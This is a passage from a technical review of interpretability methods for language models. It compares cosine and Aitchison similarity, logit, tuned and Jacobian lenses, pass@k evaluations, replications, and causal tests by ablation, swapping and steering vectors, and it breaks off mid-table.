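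The four-token example from the beginning had final logits of (5, 3, 2, 1) and layer-40 logits of (3, 1, 4, 0) for "Paris", "London", "France" and "the". The same pair of predictions can give very different cosines:

| Treatment of the logits | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| Add 10 to every logit | 0.99 |
| Centre each set | 0.43 |
| Centre and weight by final probability | 0.58 |

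Centring subtracts the average logit from every logit. This removes the arbitrary constant, because adding 10 to every logit also raises the average by 10. Centring logits gives the same result as centring log-probabilities, since the two differ only by a constant. Cosine similarity between centred log-probabilities comes from Aitchison geometry, a way of comparing sets of proportions that add up to one.

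Plain centring still gives a token with a probability of one in a billion as much weight as "Paris". Belrose and colleagues therefore use a weighted version, which they call Aitchison similarity. Its inner product is

⟨p, q⟩_w = Σ_i w_i log(p_i / g_w(p)) log(q_i / g_w(q))

where g_w is the weighted geometric mean of a distribution's probabilities, and dividing by it does the centring. To get the similarity, one divides the inner product by the lengths of the two vectors, measured with the same weights. Belrose and colleagues take the weights from the model's final distribution before any intervention. In the example, this raises the similarity from 0.43 to 0.58, because "France", on which the two predictions differ most, has a final probability of only 0.04. They apply the measure to changes in predictions, to check whether altering a state moves the lens's output and the model's output in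 the same direction.

Centring doesn't remove what different prompts have in common. Words like "the" have high logits on many prompts, so even unrelated predictions can have a high Aitchison similarity, just as a shared component inflates the cosine between hidden states. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (2026) makes a related point about attention weights, which also come from a softmax. Adding the same set of biases to both sets of logits changes their cosine similarity but not the Aitchison distance between them. To remove the shared part, a researcher also has to subtract each token's average logit over many prompts.

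Centring also does not make logit comparisons agree with KL divergence. Suppose one prediction gives "xylophone" a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a trillion. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 13.8, which can noticeably change an unweighted cosine, but "xylophone" contributes only about 0.00001 to the KL divergence from the first prediction to the second.

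Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, give limits for this mismatch. When they compare two models, the average squared distance between centred logits is always at least twice the KL divergence. It can also be much larger, up to

(4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

where τ is the lowest probability that either model gives any token. If τ is one in a million, the factor is about 760 million, so a small KL divergence says almost nothing about how close the logits are. Two models can also be arbitrarily close in KL divergence when no linear map would make their hidden states similar.

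### Three measures on ambiguous words

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared hidden states, logits and predictions for words with two meanings, such as "bank" or "mouse". They put each word into two different sentences and ran both through GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. Activation distance is one minus the cosine between the word's two hidden states, and logit distance is one minus the cosine between their logit-lens logits. They compared the resulting predictions using KL divergence.

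The table gives average values for GPT-2 on words with related meanings and median values for Llama on words with unrelated meanings. Some of Llama's KL divergences were infinite, so Scott and colleagues converted them to ranks between 0 and 1.

| Model | Measure | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Activation distance | 0.064 | 0.188 | 0.153 |
| GPT-2 Small | Logit distance | 0.101 | 0.290 | 0.410 |
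| GPT-2 Small | KL divergence | 1.40 | 8.60 | 16.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Activation distance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Logit distance | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | KL divergence (rank) | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |

Between the middle and late layers of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, the hidden states became more alike while the predictions moved further apart. In Qwen, for example, activation distance fell from 0.63 to 0.42 as the KL rank rose from 0.53 to 0.89. Logit distance also fell in Llama and Qwen but kept rising in GPT-2, so measuring cosine similarity on logits instead of hidden states doesn't reliably reflect how the predictions change.

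Scott and colleagues conclude that predictions differed most where the states were closest together. Their figures support a weaker claim, since activation distances were smaller in the late layers than in the middle layers, but no smaller than in the early layers.

More confident predictions may also account for part of the rise in KL divergence. The logits (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0 and a KL divergence of 0.46. Multiplying both by ten leaves the cosine at 0 but raises the KL divergence to about 10. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying the states by W_U but don't mention the final normalisation. If they left it out, the growing length of the residual stream would have made the late predictions more confident and raised the KL divergence.

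The late fall in activation distance may have little to do with ambiguity. A control experiment compared the states of the same word in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". These distances were smaller than those for the ambiguous words at every layer of Llama, but they also fell between the middle and late layers, by 15% compared with 12% for the ambiguous words. A general change in the geometry, such as a growing shared component, could explain both falls.

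Some of the sentence pairs can't test how a model represents a word's meaning at the word itself. For example, one pair is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". All three models process text from left to right, so the state at "pen" is identical in both sentences and every distance there must be zero. This pair still passed a check that required a KL divergence above 0.5 between the two predictions, so the check must have used a different position. This problem weakens the conclusions about word meaning more than it weakens the comparison of metrics, which needs only pairs of states measured in several ways.

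Scott and colleagues also moved a state from one sentence into the other and let the model finish. After swaps in the late layers, about 95% of the top ten tokens matched those of the source sentence, compared with roughly 25% to 35% for the early layers. The late states therefore contained what the model needed for its prediction, even though they were similar to each other. However, near the last layer this result is almost guaranteed if the prediction comes from the swapped position, because few updates remain to change the state.

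### What each combination supports

Whether a cosine is high or low depends on the baseline for that layer and position. Once that baseline is known, each combination of cosine similarity and top-K agreement narrows down the possible explanations and suggests a further check.

| Cosine | Top tokens | Likely explanations | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Same | The states support similar predictions at this position, or the match comes from what all states share | Compare with shuffled prompts |
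| High | Different | A large common part hides a small but decisive difference, or the top tokens are nearly tied | Compare the gap between the two tokens' logits in each state |
| Low | Same | The states differ in directions that don't affect these tokens, or the lists contain only common words | Swap the states and run the remaining layers |
| Low | Different | The states contain different information, or store it in different coordinates | Repeat with a fitted lens |

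KL divergence helps interpret cases that a ranking leaves unclear. If the top tokens differ but the KL divergence is small, the leading tokens probably have similar probabilities. If the top tokens match but the KL divergence is large, the model may be much more confident in one case than in the other, or the predictions may differ on lower-ranked tokens.

A low cosine with matching top tokens needs especially careful interpretation at intermediate layers, because later layers can use directions that the lens does not read. The states (10, 1, 0) and (10, 1, 20) both rank A first. If the next layer subtracts a tenth of the third coordinate from the second, they become (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 20), and the second state now ranks B first. Both states did favour A at the earlier layer, but the low cosine reflected a difference that later changed the second state's top token.

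## Matching the final output versus finding intermediate steps

A lens can score badly against the final output because it shows an intermediate step the model computed. Suppose two lenses read three layers at the end of the Louvre prompt, for which the model outputs "Paris".

| Layer | Top token, lens X | Top token, lens Y |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Paris | France |
| 50 | Paris | France |
| 60 | Paris | Paris |

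Lens X scores 3/3 and lens Y scores 1/3 at K = 1 when the target is the final output, "Paris". If the target is "France", lens Y finds it and lens X never does. The two targets conflict at K = 1 because a layer can't rank both tokens first. A larger K can include both, but KL divergence still penalizes a lens for giving probability to "France", because that probability has to come from tokens that the model might actually output.

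For some questions, the right target is the true probabilities in the data, rather than the model's final output or an intermediate step. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports tests on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose true next-symbol probabilities are known. Tuned-lens predictions from the early to middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the language model's final output was. One possible reason is that later layers apply patterns learned in pretraining that don't suit the artificial sequences. Scoring the earlier predictions against the final output would make them look unfinished, even though they were more accurate.

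### One appendix, two rankings

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tested the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens against both intermediate concepts and the final output.

The evaluation of intermediate concepts used pass@k, which counts the concepts chosen in advance that were found at any layer, and summarised it by the area under its curve. The six sets of prompts covered multi-hop questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos.

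The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-hop questions and associations and substantial on the other four. Even a J-lens fitted on ten prompts beat the other two lenses. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. There, the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token was unlikely to show the concept.

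The same appendix compares each lens with the model's next-token distribution, using KL divergence, top-token accuracy and entropy at every layer. The tuned lens did best at every depth, as expected, because it is trained to minimise that KL divergence. The J-lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. A researcher who ran only this test would therefore reject the J-lens, even though it did best on the other test.

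### How the tuned lens skips a step

Gurnee and colleagues also show the three lenses side by side on individual prompts. The answer to one multi-hop prompt is "red", apparently the colour of Mars. The top tokens for that prompt are listed below, with layers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Lens | Top tokens, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
| J-lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, with "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers |
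| Tuned lens | "red" from layer 38 onward |

"Mars" appeared further down the tuned lens's list at some layers, so a large enough k would recover it. Gurnee and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate how the other two lenses fail, so the example helps explain the pass@k result but adds little evidence for it.

Their explanation is that early layers already give away the answer's category, such as a colour, and the tuned lens then shows the likeliest member of that category at every later layer. The training objective rewards exactly this. For a given state h, the distribution with the lowest average KL divergence from the final output is

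q*(h) = E[p | h]

which is the average of the model's final distributions p over all the contexts that produce h. An affine map can only approximate this average, but training pushes it in that direction.

Suppose the state at layer 38 encodes only that the answer will be a colour, and that in such contexts the model's final distributions average 0.30 for "red", 0.25 for "blue" and less for every other token. The best possible lens then ranks "red" first, although the model hasn't yet computed which colour to output. If the state also encodes Mars, the average covers only questions about the colour of Mars, and "red" comes first again. Showing "Mars" wouldn't improve the lens's match to the final output in either case, because "Mars" is not the token the model is about to output.

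An early "red" could therefore mean that the model has already computed its answer or that the lens defaults to a common answer that happens to match. A question with a less common answer, such as "violet", would help to separate the two. If the lens still outputs "red" at layer 38 for that question, it was defaulting to a common answer.

Researchers still use the tuned lens to look for intermediate concepts. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) applies it to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, ranking the first token of the bridge entity at every layer. One position it examines is the end of the subject's name in the question, where the next token is usually an ordinary word. Similarly, the next token was a full stop or line break in the two sets where the tuned lens found almost nothing. Failing to find the bridge entity with this lens is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't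 represent it. The study also uses linear probes, which don't have this bias toward the next token.

The Mars example also suggests why the J-lens's lead on multi-hop questions was modest. Both it and the logit lens ranked "Mars" first at some layer, so both would pass at k = 1. Scoring at any layer gives no credit for finding a concept earlier, as Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, points out in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. A version of the J-lens that counts effects only on the current token did only slightly better than the logit lens on these tests, although Gurnee and colleagues found its output better in the earlier layers. Nanda's explanation is that the concepts probably remain in the state until later layers, where the logit lens can read them too. He attributes most of the full J-lens's lead to counting effects on future tokens as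 well.

### Is poor agreement a feature?

Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens's poor agreement with the output as "a feature rather than a defect". They argue that the directions that best predict the output aren't the ones that best reveal or drive the computation. The pass@k results support the claim about revealing the computation, but the claim about driving it depends on ablations and swaps.

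*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) also found, on a different task, that a lens can match the output better and be less useful. It used lenses to choose the layer of Gemma 2 2B at which to add a steering vector, and compared each choice with the best of all 26 layers. The logit lens picked the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five families of tasks, while the tuned lens did so for one. For analogies, the tuned lens's choice was three layers too early and gave only 8% of the best layer's effect. The study covers one small model and five families, but it used an independent measure of success.

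Low agreement with the model's final output is not by itself evidence that a lens reveals intermediate steps, because a lens that returned random tokens would agree even less. The J-lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, so its low agreement there is not an advantage.

A researcher has to name the target before looking for intermediate steps, because a search through many layers and tokens will usually turn up a few words that look like steps even if they are noise. "Color" is a plausible step towards "red", but finding it counts as a test result only if someone wrote it down beforehand. The pass@k test uses targets named in advance, unlike a display of interesting top tokens.

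The J-lens doesn't always agree with the output less than the logit lens does. *JLence*, a hobby reproduction on four open models, measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's own. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the logit lens matched as often as the J-lens or more often in the middle layers. On the 7B version, the J-lens matched 10.7% of the time at layer 19, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens, and it also led through layers 19 to 26 of Gemma 2 9B. This doesn't contradict the KL results for Claude, since a lens can pick the right top token more often and still have a worse distribution overall. But if low agreement made a lens better, the J-lens would count as worse on the 7B model than on the 1.5B one. The safer conclusion is that agreement with the output doesn't measure how well a lens finds intermediate steps.

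### What a fixed target leaves open

The designers of the J-lens also wrote the test. The documentation for *jacobian-lens*, the code that accompanies the paper, describes the evaluation prompts as synthetic and written by Anthropic. Anthropic has released the prompts, so other researchers can run the same test on other lenses and models. However, the six sets of prompts may not be typical of the reasoning people want to study.

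Every target was also a single token. This makes scoring simple but excludes many names and technical terms, and a token that is only part of a word can be ambiguous. Barez and colleagues note that "photo" in a J-lens list might stand for photoperiodism or for some other word. *Silent Dissent* (2026) covers longer names by looking up the first token of each important word and taking the best rank among them. This allows more concepts to be tested, but a name with three important words gets three chances at a hit, so a control name needs the same number.

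More fundamentally, the test assumes the intermediate concept instead of observing it. The prompt's author decides that the model must pass through "France", but the model may reach the answer another way. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) used the logit lens to track how a model handled two-hop questions during training. At an early stage, the answer's probability rose before the intermediate concept, or bridge entity, had clearly formed, which suggests that the model had memorised the answers. Later in training, the bridge entity came first. If the model has memorised an answer, a lens that shows no bridge entity is correct, but pass@k counts this as a failure.

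A lens can also show a concept that the model doesn't use as an intermediate step. Nanda describes how a model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves basketball, Chicago and other facts before it is clear which ones will be needed. Similarly, a state that represents the Louvre may also represent France, whatever the question is. The J-lens is well suited to showing such associations, because a mention of the Louvre makes the model more likely to mention France later. A prompt such as "The number of letters in the word Louvre is" would be a useful control, because answering it doesn't require France. If "France" ranks just as high there, its appearance on the original prompt isn't evidence of a reasoning step.

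Gurnee and colleagues rank the lenses against one another rather than against such a control. They use the same prompts and search the same layers for all three, which makes the comparison fairer, but a lens biased toward associated words could still have an advantage.

The J-lens also misses some directions that the model uses. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that it favours "coherent features", roughly the directions along which small changes grow strongly and consistently as they pass through the network. Consistency matters because the J-lens averages effects across contexts. If strengthening a direction raises the score of "France" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average effect is zero, and the J-lens can't show "France" however much the model uses that direction.

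### Independent checks

Other tests of the J-lens differ in what they use as the target, and this accounts for some of their apparent disagreements.

The LessWrong post on the informal GPT-2 test concluded that the J-lens had failed to replicate. On 60 prompts, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's own top next token at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst on that kind of target, so this result agrees with theirs. The test didn't look for intermediate concepts, so it isn't evidence about whether the J-lens can find them.

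The same test also scored the tokens at the next five positions, which the J-lens should be relatively good at anticipating because this is close to its stated purpose. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, however, it gave these tokens log-probabilities about 8 to 9 lower than the logit lens did, which makes them thousands of times less likely. This failure is harder to dismiss than the first result, and refitting with 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference. But these are very small models from 2019, on which the logit lens is known to work well.

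The GPT-2 test also shows that common tokens can inflate an output-agreement score. In their last step, both lenses add a constant to each token's logit. The constant differs by token but is the same for both lenses, and it had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing it at the earliest layer moved the rank of the model's top token from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give an average rank of about 25,000, so the J-lens did better than random at that layer only because of the constant. The logit lens still scored better than the J-lens at every layer, so token frequency inflated both scores but doesn't explain the gap between them.

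In another variation, the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian matrix, and the J-lens then won at 7 of the 11 layers. It beat a lens that used the prompt even though its own output was nearly constant, with only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

Some more favourable reports also use the final answer as the target. *JLence* gave its models a prompt asking for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, and tracked the rank of "Paris". In Gemma 2 9B, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of 42, while the logit lens didn't rank it highly until layer 31. But Gurnee and colleagues count an early answer against the tuned lens. The tower is also in Paris, so the model could have reached the answer without identifying France. The more relevant result is that the J-lens ranked "France" just below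 "Paris" from layer 25 to layer 40.

*MicroLens* (2026) avoids that shortcut by using a landmark outside the country's capital. On its example question, the J-lens ranked "Canberra" first from layer 25 of Gemma 3 4B's 34 layers, and the logit lens from layer 27. This two-layer gap is much smaller than the one in the Eiffel Tower example, but it comes from a single question, and the target is again the final answer.

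*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example in which a model was describing a ball game while avoiding the word "ball". At layer 42, the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens showed punctuation fragments at about 0.001. One example doesn't show how often such a large difference occurs.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, make a larger comparison using Minerva 7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They wrote prompts that contained a falsehood, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". When the model went along with the falsehood, they checked whether the true answer ("Paris") was in a lens's top ten. This target resembles an intermediate concept in that the model doesn't output it.

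Of 29 such errors, the J-lens showed the true answer in 25, including all 21 where the logit lens showed it. If the lenses were equally good, each of the four cases where they differed would be equally likely to favor either lens, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. Even if every such case favored the same lens, at least six would be needed for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

The difference also depends on K. In the four disputed cases, the true answer ranked eighth or ninth with the J-lens and between 17th and 21st with the logit lens. At K = 25, the logit lens would have found all four too. The J-lens found more true answers in every band of layers, but the bands reuse the same prompts, so they aren't separate confirmations. In the earliest band, each lens found answers that the other missed.

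Davide and Collovà acknowledge further limits. The prompts reuse 25 facts in five wordings, and 18 of the 25 hits come from one wording. Restricting the facts to single-token answers favours names common enough to have their own token. They didn't test a tuned lens. They also give no false-positive rate for either lens, so a loose association between "capital of France" and "Paris" could explain some of the hits. The result is consistent with a small advantage for the J-lens but doesn't establish one.

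Nanda's replication is the closest to the original test. It appears among the invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). Anthropic sent him an advance draft, but he and two colleagues used a different model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and created new prompts. They fitted the lens on 25 sequences. Their results varied by type of prompt:

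| Type of prompt | J-lens's lead over the logit lens in Gurnee and colleagues' test | Nanda's result |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | Substantial | Replicated |
| Typo | Substantial | Replicated |
| Association | Modest | Poor scores, but judged a success on inspection |
| Multi-hop | Modest | Ambiguous |
| Arithmetic | Substantial | Failed |
| Poetry | Substantial | Failed |

Two clear successes out of six is a weaker record than the original ranking suggests. But the failures aren't strong evidence against the J-lens, since Nanda says that mistakes in the experiment or a less capable model could explain them. The association result depends on his judgement. The prompts allowed only one correct word, and he saw related words rank much higher than others. That is a reasonable basis for leniency, but it isn't a target fixed in advance.

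The replication also used a different score, the harmonic mean of the concept's rank, which is one divided by the average of 1/rank, so lower is better. In the earlier example, lens A ranked the concept first on half the prompts and 100th on the rest, while lens B always ranked it fourth. Lens A scores better on the harmonic mean, with 1/0.505 ≈ 2.0 compared with 4 for lens B. But lens B scores better on the area under the pass@k curve up to k = 100, with 0.70 compared with 0.50. Two studies could therefore rank the same lenses differently even if their individual results were identical.

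The multi-hop result was ambiguous. Swapping the intermediate concept changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer token's direction worked better throughout, which no readout score could have shown. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related, so that changing one partly changes the other.

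## Whether the model uses what the metric finds

A lens that ranks "France" first at layer 40 of the Louvre prompt gives some evidence that the state contains information about France, but the model may still reach "Paris" without using that information. Neither cosine similarity nor precision-at-K can show whether the model uses it, because both compare states from an unmodified run, and the question is what would happen if the state were different.

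Suppose a state has one coordinate for France and one for the Louvre, and both are 1 at the end of the Louvre prompt. The later layers copy the France coordinate into the score for "Paris" in model A, and the Louvre coordinate in model B. Both models have the same intermediate state and output, so they get the same similarity scores. Setting the France coordinate to 0 distinguishes the models, because the score for "Paris" falls to 0 in model A and stays at 1 in model B.

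### Readable content and used content

Content can be readable, used, both or neither. Here are examples of each combination:

| | Model uses the content | Model doesn't use it |
|---|---|---|
| Lens shows it | "Spider", when the model gives the number of legs | "Spanish", while the model continues a Spanish passage |
| Lens doesn't show it | The length of a line, while the model decides where to break it | Nothing to find, or a leftover that the lens misses |

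The first three examples come from the tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For the line-length example, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage with line breaks. The model broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have been using some information about line length, but the J-lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When they asked for the character count instead, the model answered 46 and the J-lens showed numbers at 20 positions.

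Swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer to 65. The same swap changed the answer from F to S when the question was which letter the count starts with, but it didn't move the line breaks. Results were similar across 11 passages. A researcher who looked only at the line-breaking task would have found no number in the lens and no effect from the swap, and might have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't tracking length.

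The bottom-right cell is the hardest to establish for the same reason. Even if the readout and an intervention along the lens's own directions both fail, the model may store the content in a form that both missed.

### Removing and swapping a direction

Each lens gives every token a direction in the hidden state. Ablating the direction v for an intermediate concept removes the state's component along it:

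h' = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

The model then runs its remaining layers on h', and the researcher measures the KL divergence between the original and new outputs. Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating J-lens directions on multi-hop prompts caused about twice the divergence of ablating logit-lens or tuned-lens directions. This shows that the J-lens directions affect the output more, but not that they affect it in the expected way. Removing "France" might produce the same KL divergence whether it changed "Paris" to "Rome" or to a comma.

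A swap tests a more specific prediction. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the directions for the original concept and its replacement. The researcher finds the pair of coordinates c that best expresses the state in terms of those two directions, exchanges them, and leaves the rest of the state alone:

c = V⁺h

h' = h + V(c_swapped − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which accounts for any overlap between the two directions. For example, suppose France's direction is (1, 0, 0), Italy's is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the state is (5, 0, 2). The coordinates are 5 for France and 0 for Italy, although the plain dot product with Italy's direction is 3. Swapping the coordinates changes the state to (3, 4, 2), which has coordinates of 0 for France and 5 for Italy.

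On the 50 two-hop prompts, swaps worked in 70% of trials on both Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions worked substantially less often on all three models. The lens that agreed least with the final output had the largest causal effects, which supports Gurnee and colleagues' claim that its directions have more influence on the model's computation.

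The swap from "spider" to "ant" could also change the answer directly, without the model working out how many legs an ant has, if the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers at different depths. Concept swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than answer swaps, which overlap with the answer's direction wouldn't explain.

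Swaps worked less well when the same concept was needed to answer different kinds of question. Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China, for example, in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101.

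Swaps failed mostly where the undisturbed state had a low cosine similarity with the concept's J-lens direction. Countries had the highest cosines and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly. A readout score can therefore help predict which swaps will work, but only running the swaps shows that they do. Number words may have swapped poorly because the model handles small numbers by a different route, or because it uses directions that the J-lens doesn't capture.

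Another of their experiments suggests that a small part of a vector can have more effect than the rest. For each unspoken concept, they built a direction without using the J-lens, by averaging states over prompts that imply the concept and subtracting the average over all concepts. They then split the direction into an approximation made from 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for 10–15% of the variance. If the parts are perpendicular, that part has a cosine of 0.32 to 0.39 with the full direction, while the remainder has a cosine of 0.92 to 0.95. Yet swapping the J-lens part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. Choosing the part with the higher cosine similarity would have selected the one with less effect.

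### Function vectors: steering without a readable answer

Nadaf tested readability and causal effect across many tasks in *Steerable but Not Decodable*. To make a function vector for naming capitals, Nadaf took 15 prompts that each began with five solved examples, and the same 15 questions without examples. The vector is the difference between the average final-token states at a given layer:

function vector = mean h (with examples) − mean h (without examples)

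Adding a multiple of this vector to the state for a new question should make the model perform the task without examples in the prompt. The 12 tasks included antonyms, capitals, past tenses, Spanish translations, typical colours of objects and reversed words. Each task had eight prompt templates, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "What is the capital of {X}?". Nadaf ran every task on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, giving 72 combinations of task and model.

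For readability, Nadaf measured the logit lens's top-K accuracy on the prompts without steering, using the answer's first token. The paper gives results only for K = 10, but accuracy at K = 1 and K = 5 can't be higher. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a short continuation, usually of up to five tokens. Nadaf tried several strengths and layers and reported the best. With a threshold of 0.10 for both measures, the 72 cases divided as follows:

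| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens shows the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens doesn't show it | 10 | 1 |

Steering produced answers that the lens couldn't read more often than the lens read answers that steering couldn't produce. Nadaf had expected to find the second kind of case. The most striking example was naming capitals with the base version of Llama, where steering at layer 4 reached an accuracy of 0.88 with the best template, while the lens's top-10 accuracy was at most 0.056 at any layer.

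The difference between 10 and 3 depends on which measure of accuracy is used. The paper defines successful steering by average accuracy over the eight templates, but its counts match accuracy with the best template. Using the averages in the paper's tables, the counts become 53 readable and steerable, 8 only readable, 9 only steerable and 2 neither. The claim that steering always does at least as well as the lens also has exceptions. On Spanish translation with the base Mistral model, the lens scored 1.00 and steering 0.92.

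Two of the three cases of readable answers without steering come from the sentiment-reversal task, where Nadaf tested only whether the state pointed towards the correct polarity. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so a threshold of 0.10 is far too low.

A more basic problem is that the ten cases may not involve hidden answers at all. Without steering or examples, Llama named the correct capital only 8% of the time. The lens read states from those runs, so it may have found no capital because the model hadn't computed one. The steering result shows that the vector can cause the model to give the answer, but not that the answer was already present in a form the lens couldn't read.

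Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, which is a fairer comparison. On capitals in Llama, the lens's top-10 accuracy still didn't exceed 0.078 at any later layer. But at the last layer the logit lens gives the model's own next-token distribution, so it would have scored at least 0.88 there if 88% of continuations had begun with the expected token. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the scoring. The capital may have come a few tokens later, or begun with a different token from the one Nadaf looked for. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, by contrast, steering raised the lens's accuracy on object colours from 0.012 to 0.918.

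A tuned-lens check closed only one of 14 gaps, on naming a word's first letter in the instruction-tuned Llama, where accuracy rose from 0.047 to 0.128. The paper doesn't explain why this check covers 14 cases instead of 10. Nadaf's version of the tuned lens only rescales each coordinate and adds a constant. It can't mix coordinates, so it would fail on the earlier example in which a layer stores France in the second coordinate instead of the first. The result therefore rules out a simple difference in scale, but a rotation could still explain the remaining gaps. Nadaf also trained the lens to minimise squared distance to the final state instead of KL divergence.

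Nadaf then trained small neural networks to predict the answer from the state, each paired with a control network that learned shuffled answers. These probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the probe's top-10 accuracy was 0.912 and the control's was 0.346. Three of the other five cases were object colours. That task has only about eight possible answers, so a top-ten list can include all of them whatever the object is. The control scored 0.88 or higher in all three, so the real probe could hardly do better, and its failure there isn't good evidence that the information was absent.

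The function vectors themselves were also nearly unreadable with the logit lens. On average, correct answers made up between 0.3% and 3.5% of their top 50 tokens, depending on the model. Even vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy produced fragments such as "deo" and "aber". Nadaf suggests that the vectors act as instructions to perform a task instead of pointing to particular answers. That would explain why they work best at early layers, since later layers can still carry out the instruction. The logit lens is also least reliable at those early layers, so an unreadable vector may still be effective.

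Nadaf separately tested whether vectors from two templates were more interchangeable when their cosine similarity was higher. Across 4,032 pairings, the correlation between cosine similarity and accuracy on the other template ranged from −0.20 to 0.13, depending on the model. A smaller study by Nadaf with three tasks had found a correlation of −0.57. The task explained 40–58% of the variation in accuracy, and cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points.

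Pooling tasks can even reverse the sign of the correlation. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, it was −0.19 overall but averaged 0.14 within tasks. A vector's performance on its own template, which is measured by intervention, was a much better predictor and had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.93 with its accuracy on the other templates.

### Earlier ways to join reading and intervention

Two designs from 2023 scored a map's readout and its causal relevance together. Belrose and colleagues used causal basis extraction to find the directions that the tuned lens relies on most. The method finds the direction with the most influence on the lens, then the most influential one perpendicular to it, and so on. They defined a direction's influence as the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after setting the state's component along that direction to its average value. They then altered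 the model's own state along the same directions. In the Pythia model they examined, directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model's output.

Two outputs can change by the same amount in opposite ways, so they also measured stimulus–response alignment. This is the Aitchison similarity between the change in the lens's output after an intervention on the state (the stimulus) and the change in the model's output (the response). If the lens moves probability from "Rome" to "Paris" while the model moves it from "Paris" to "Rome", the changes may be equal in size, but the alignment is negative. Alignment was higher in later layers, as expected when few updates remain, and somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

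This is a good test of a lens that is meant to predict the output, but a poor one for intermediate concepts. Replacing France with Italy should make the lens show "Italy" and the model output "Rome". Those changes involve different tokens, so the alignment could be low even if the model used the concept as the researcher thought.

Hernandez and colleagues (2023) studied maps for single relations. As Gurnee and colleagues explain, they used Jacobians to derive a linear map from a subject to the related object, so that a map for "plays the instrument" turns "Miles Davis" into "trumpet". If s is the subject's state and o the object's, the map is

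o ≈ Ws + b

Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's own prediction, which is agreement at K = 1. To measure causality, researchers use the map in reverse. They solve WΔs = o' − o to find the change in the subject's state that should turn object o into o', add Δs to that state, and check whether the model now predicts the new object. Unlike faithfulness, which researchers can measure without altering the model's state, causality tests whether changing that state changes the output as the map predicts.

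Inverting a linear map W can require extreme edits to the subject's state. If W multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1, changing the output by (2, 1) requires changing the state by (1, 10). Hernandez and colleagues therefore used an approximate inverse that drops the weakest directions, which would reduce the change in this example to (1, 0).

### How interventions can mislead

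An intervention can produce an effect that the model never produces by itself, or hide one that it does. Different controls address the main causes:

| Problem | Misleading result | Control |
|---|---|---|
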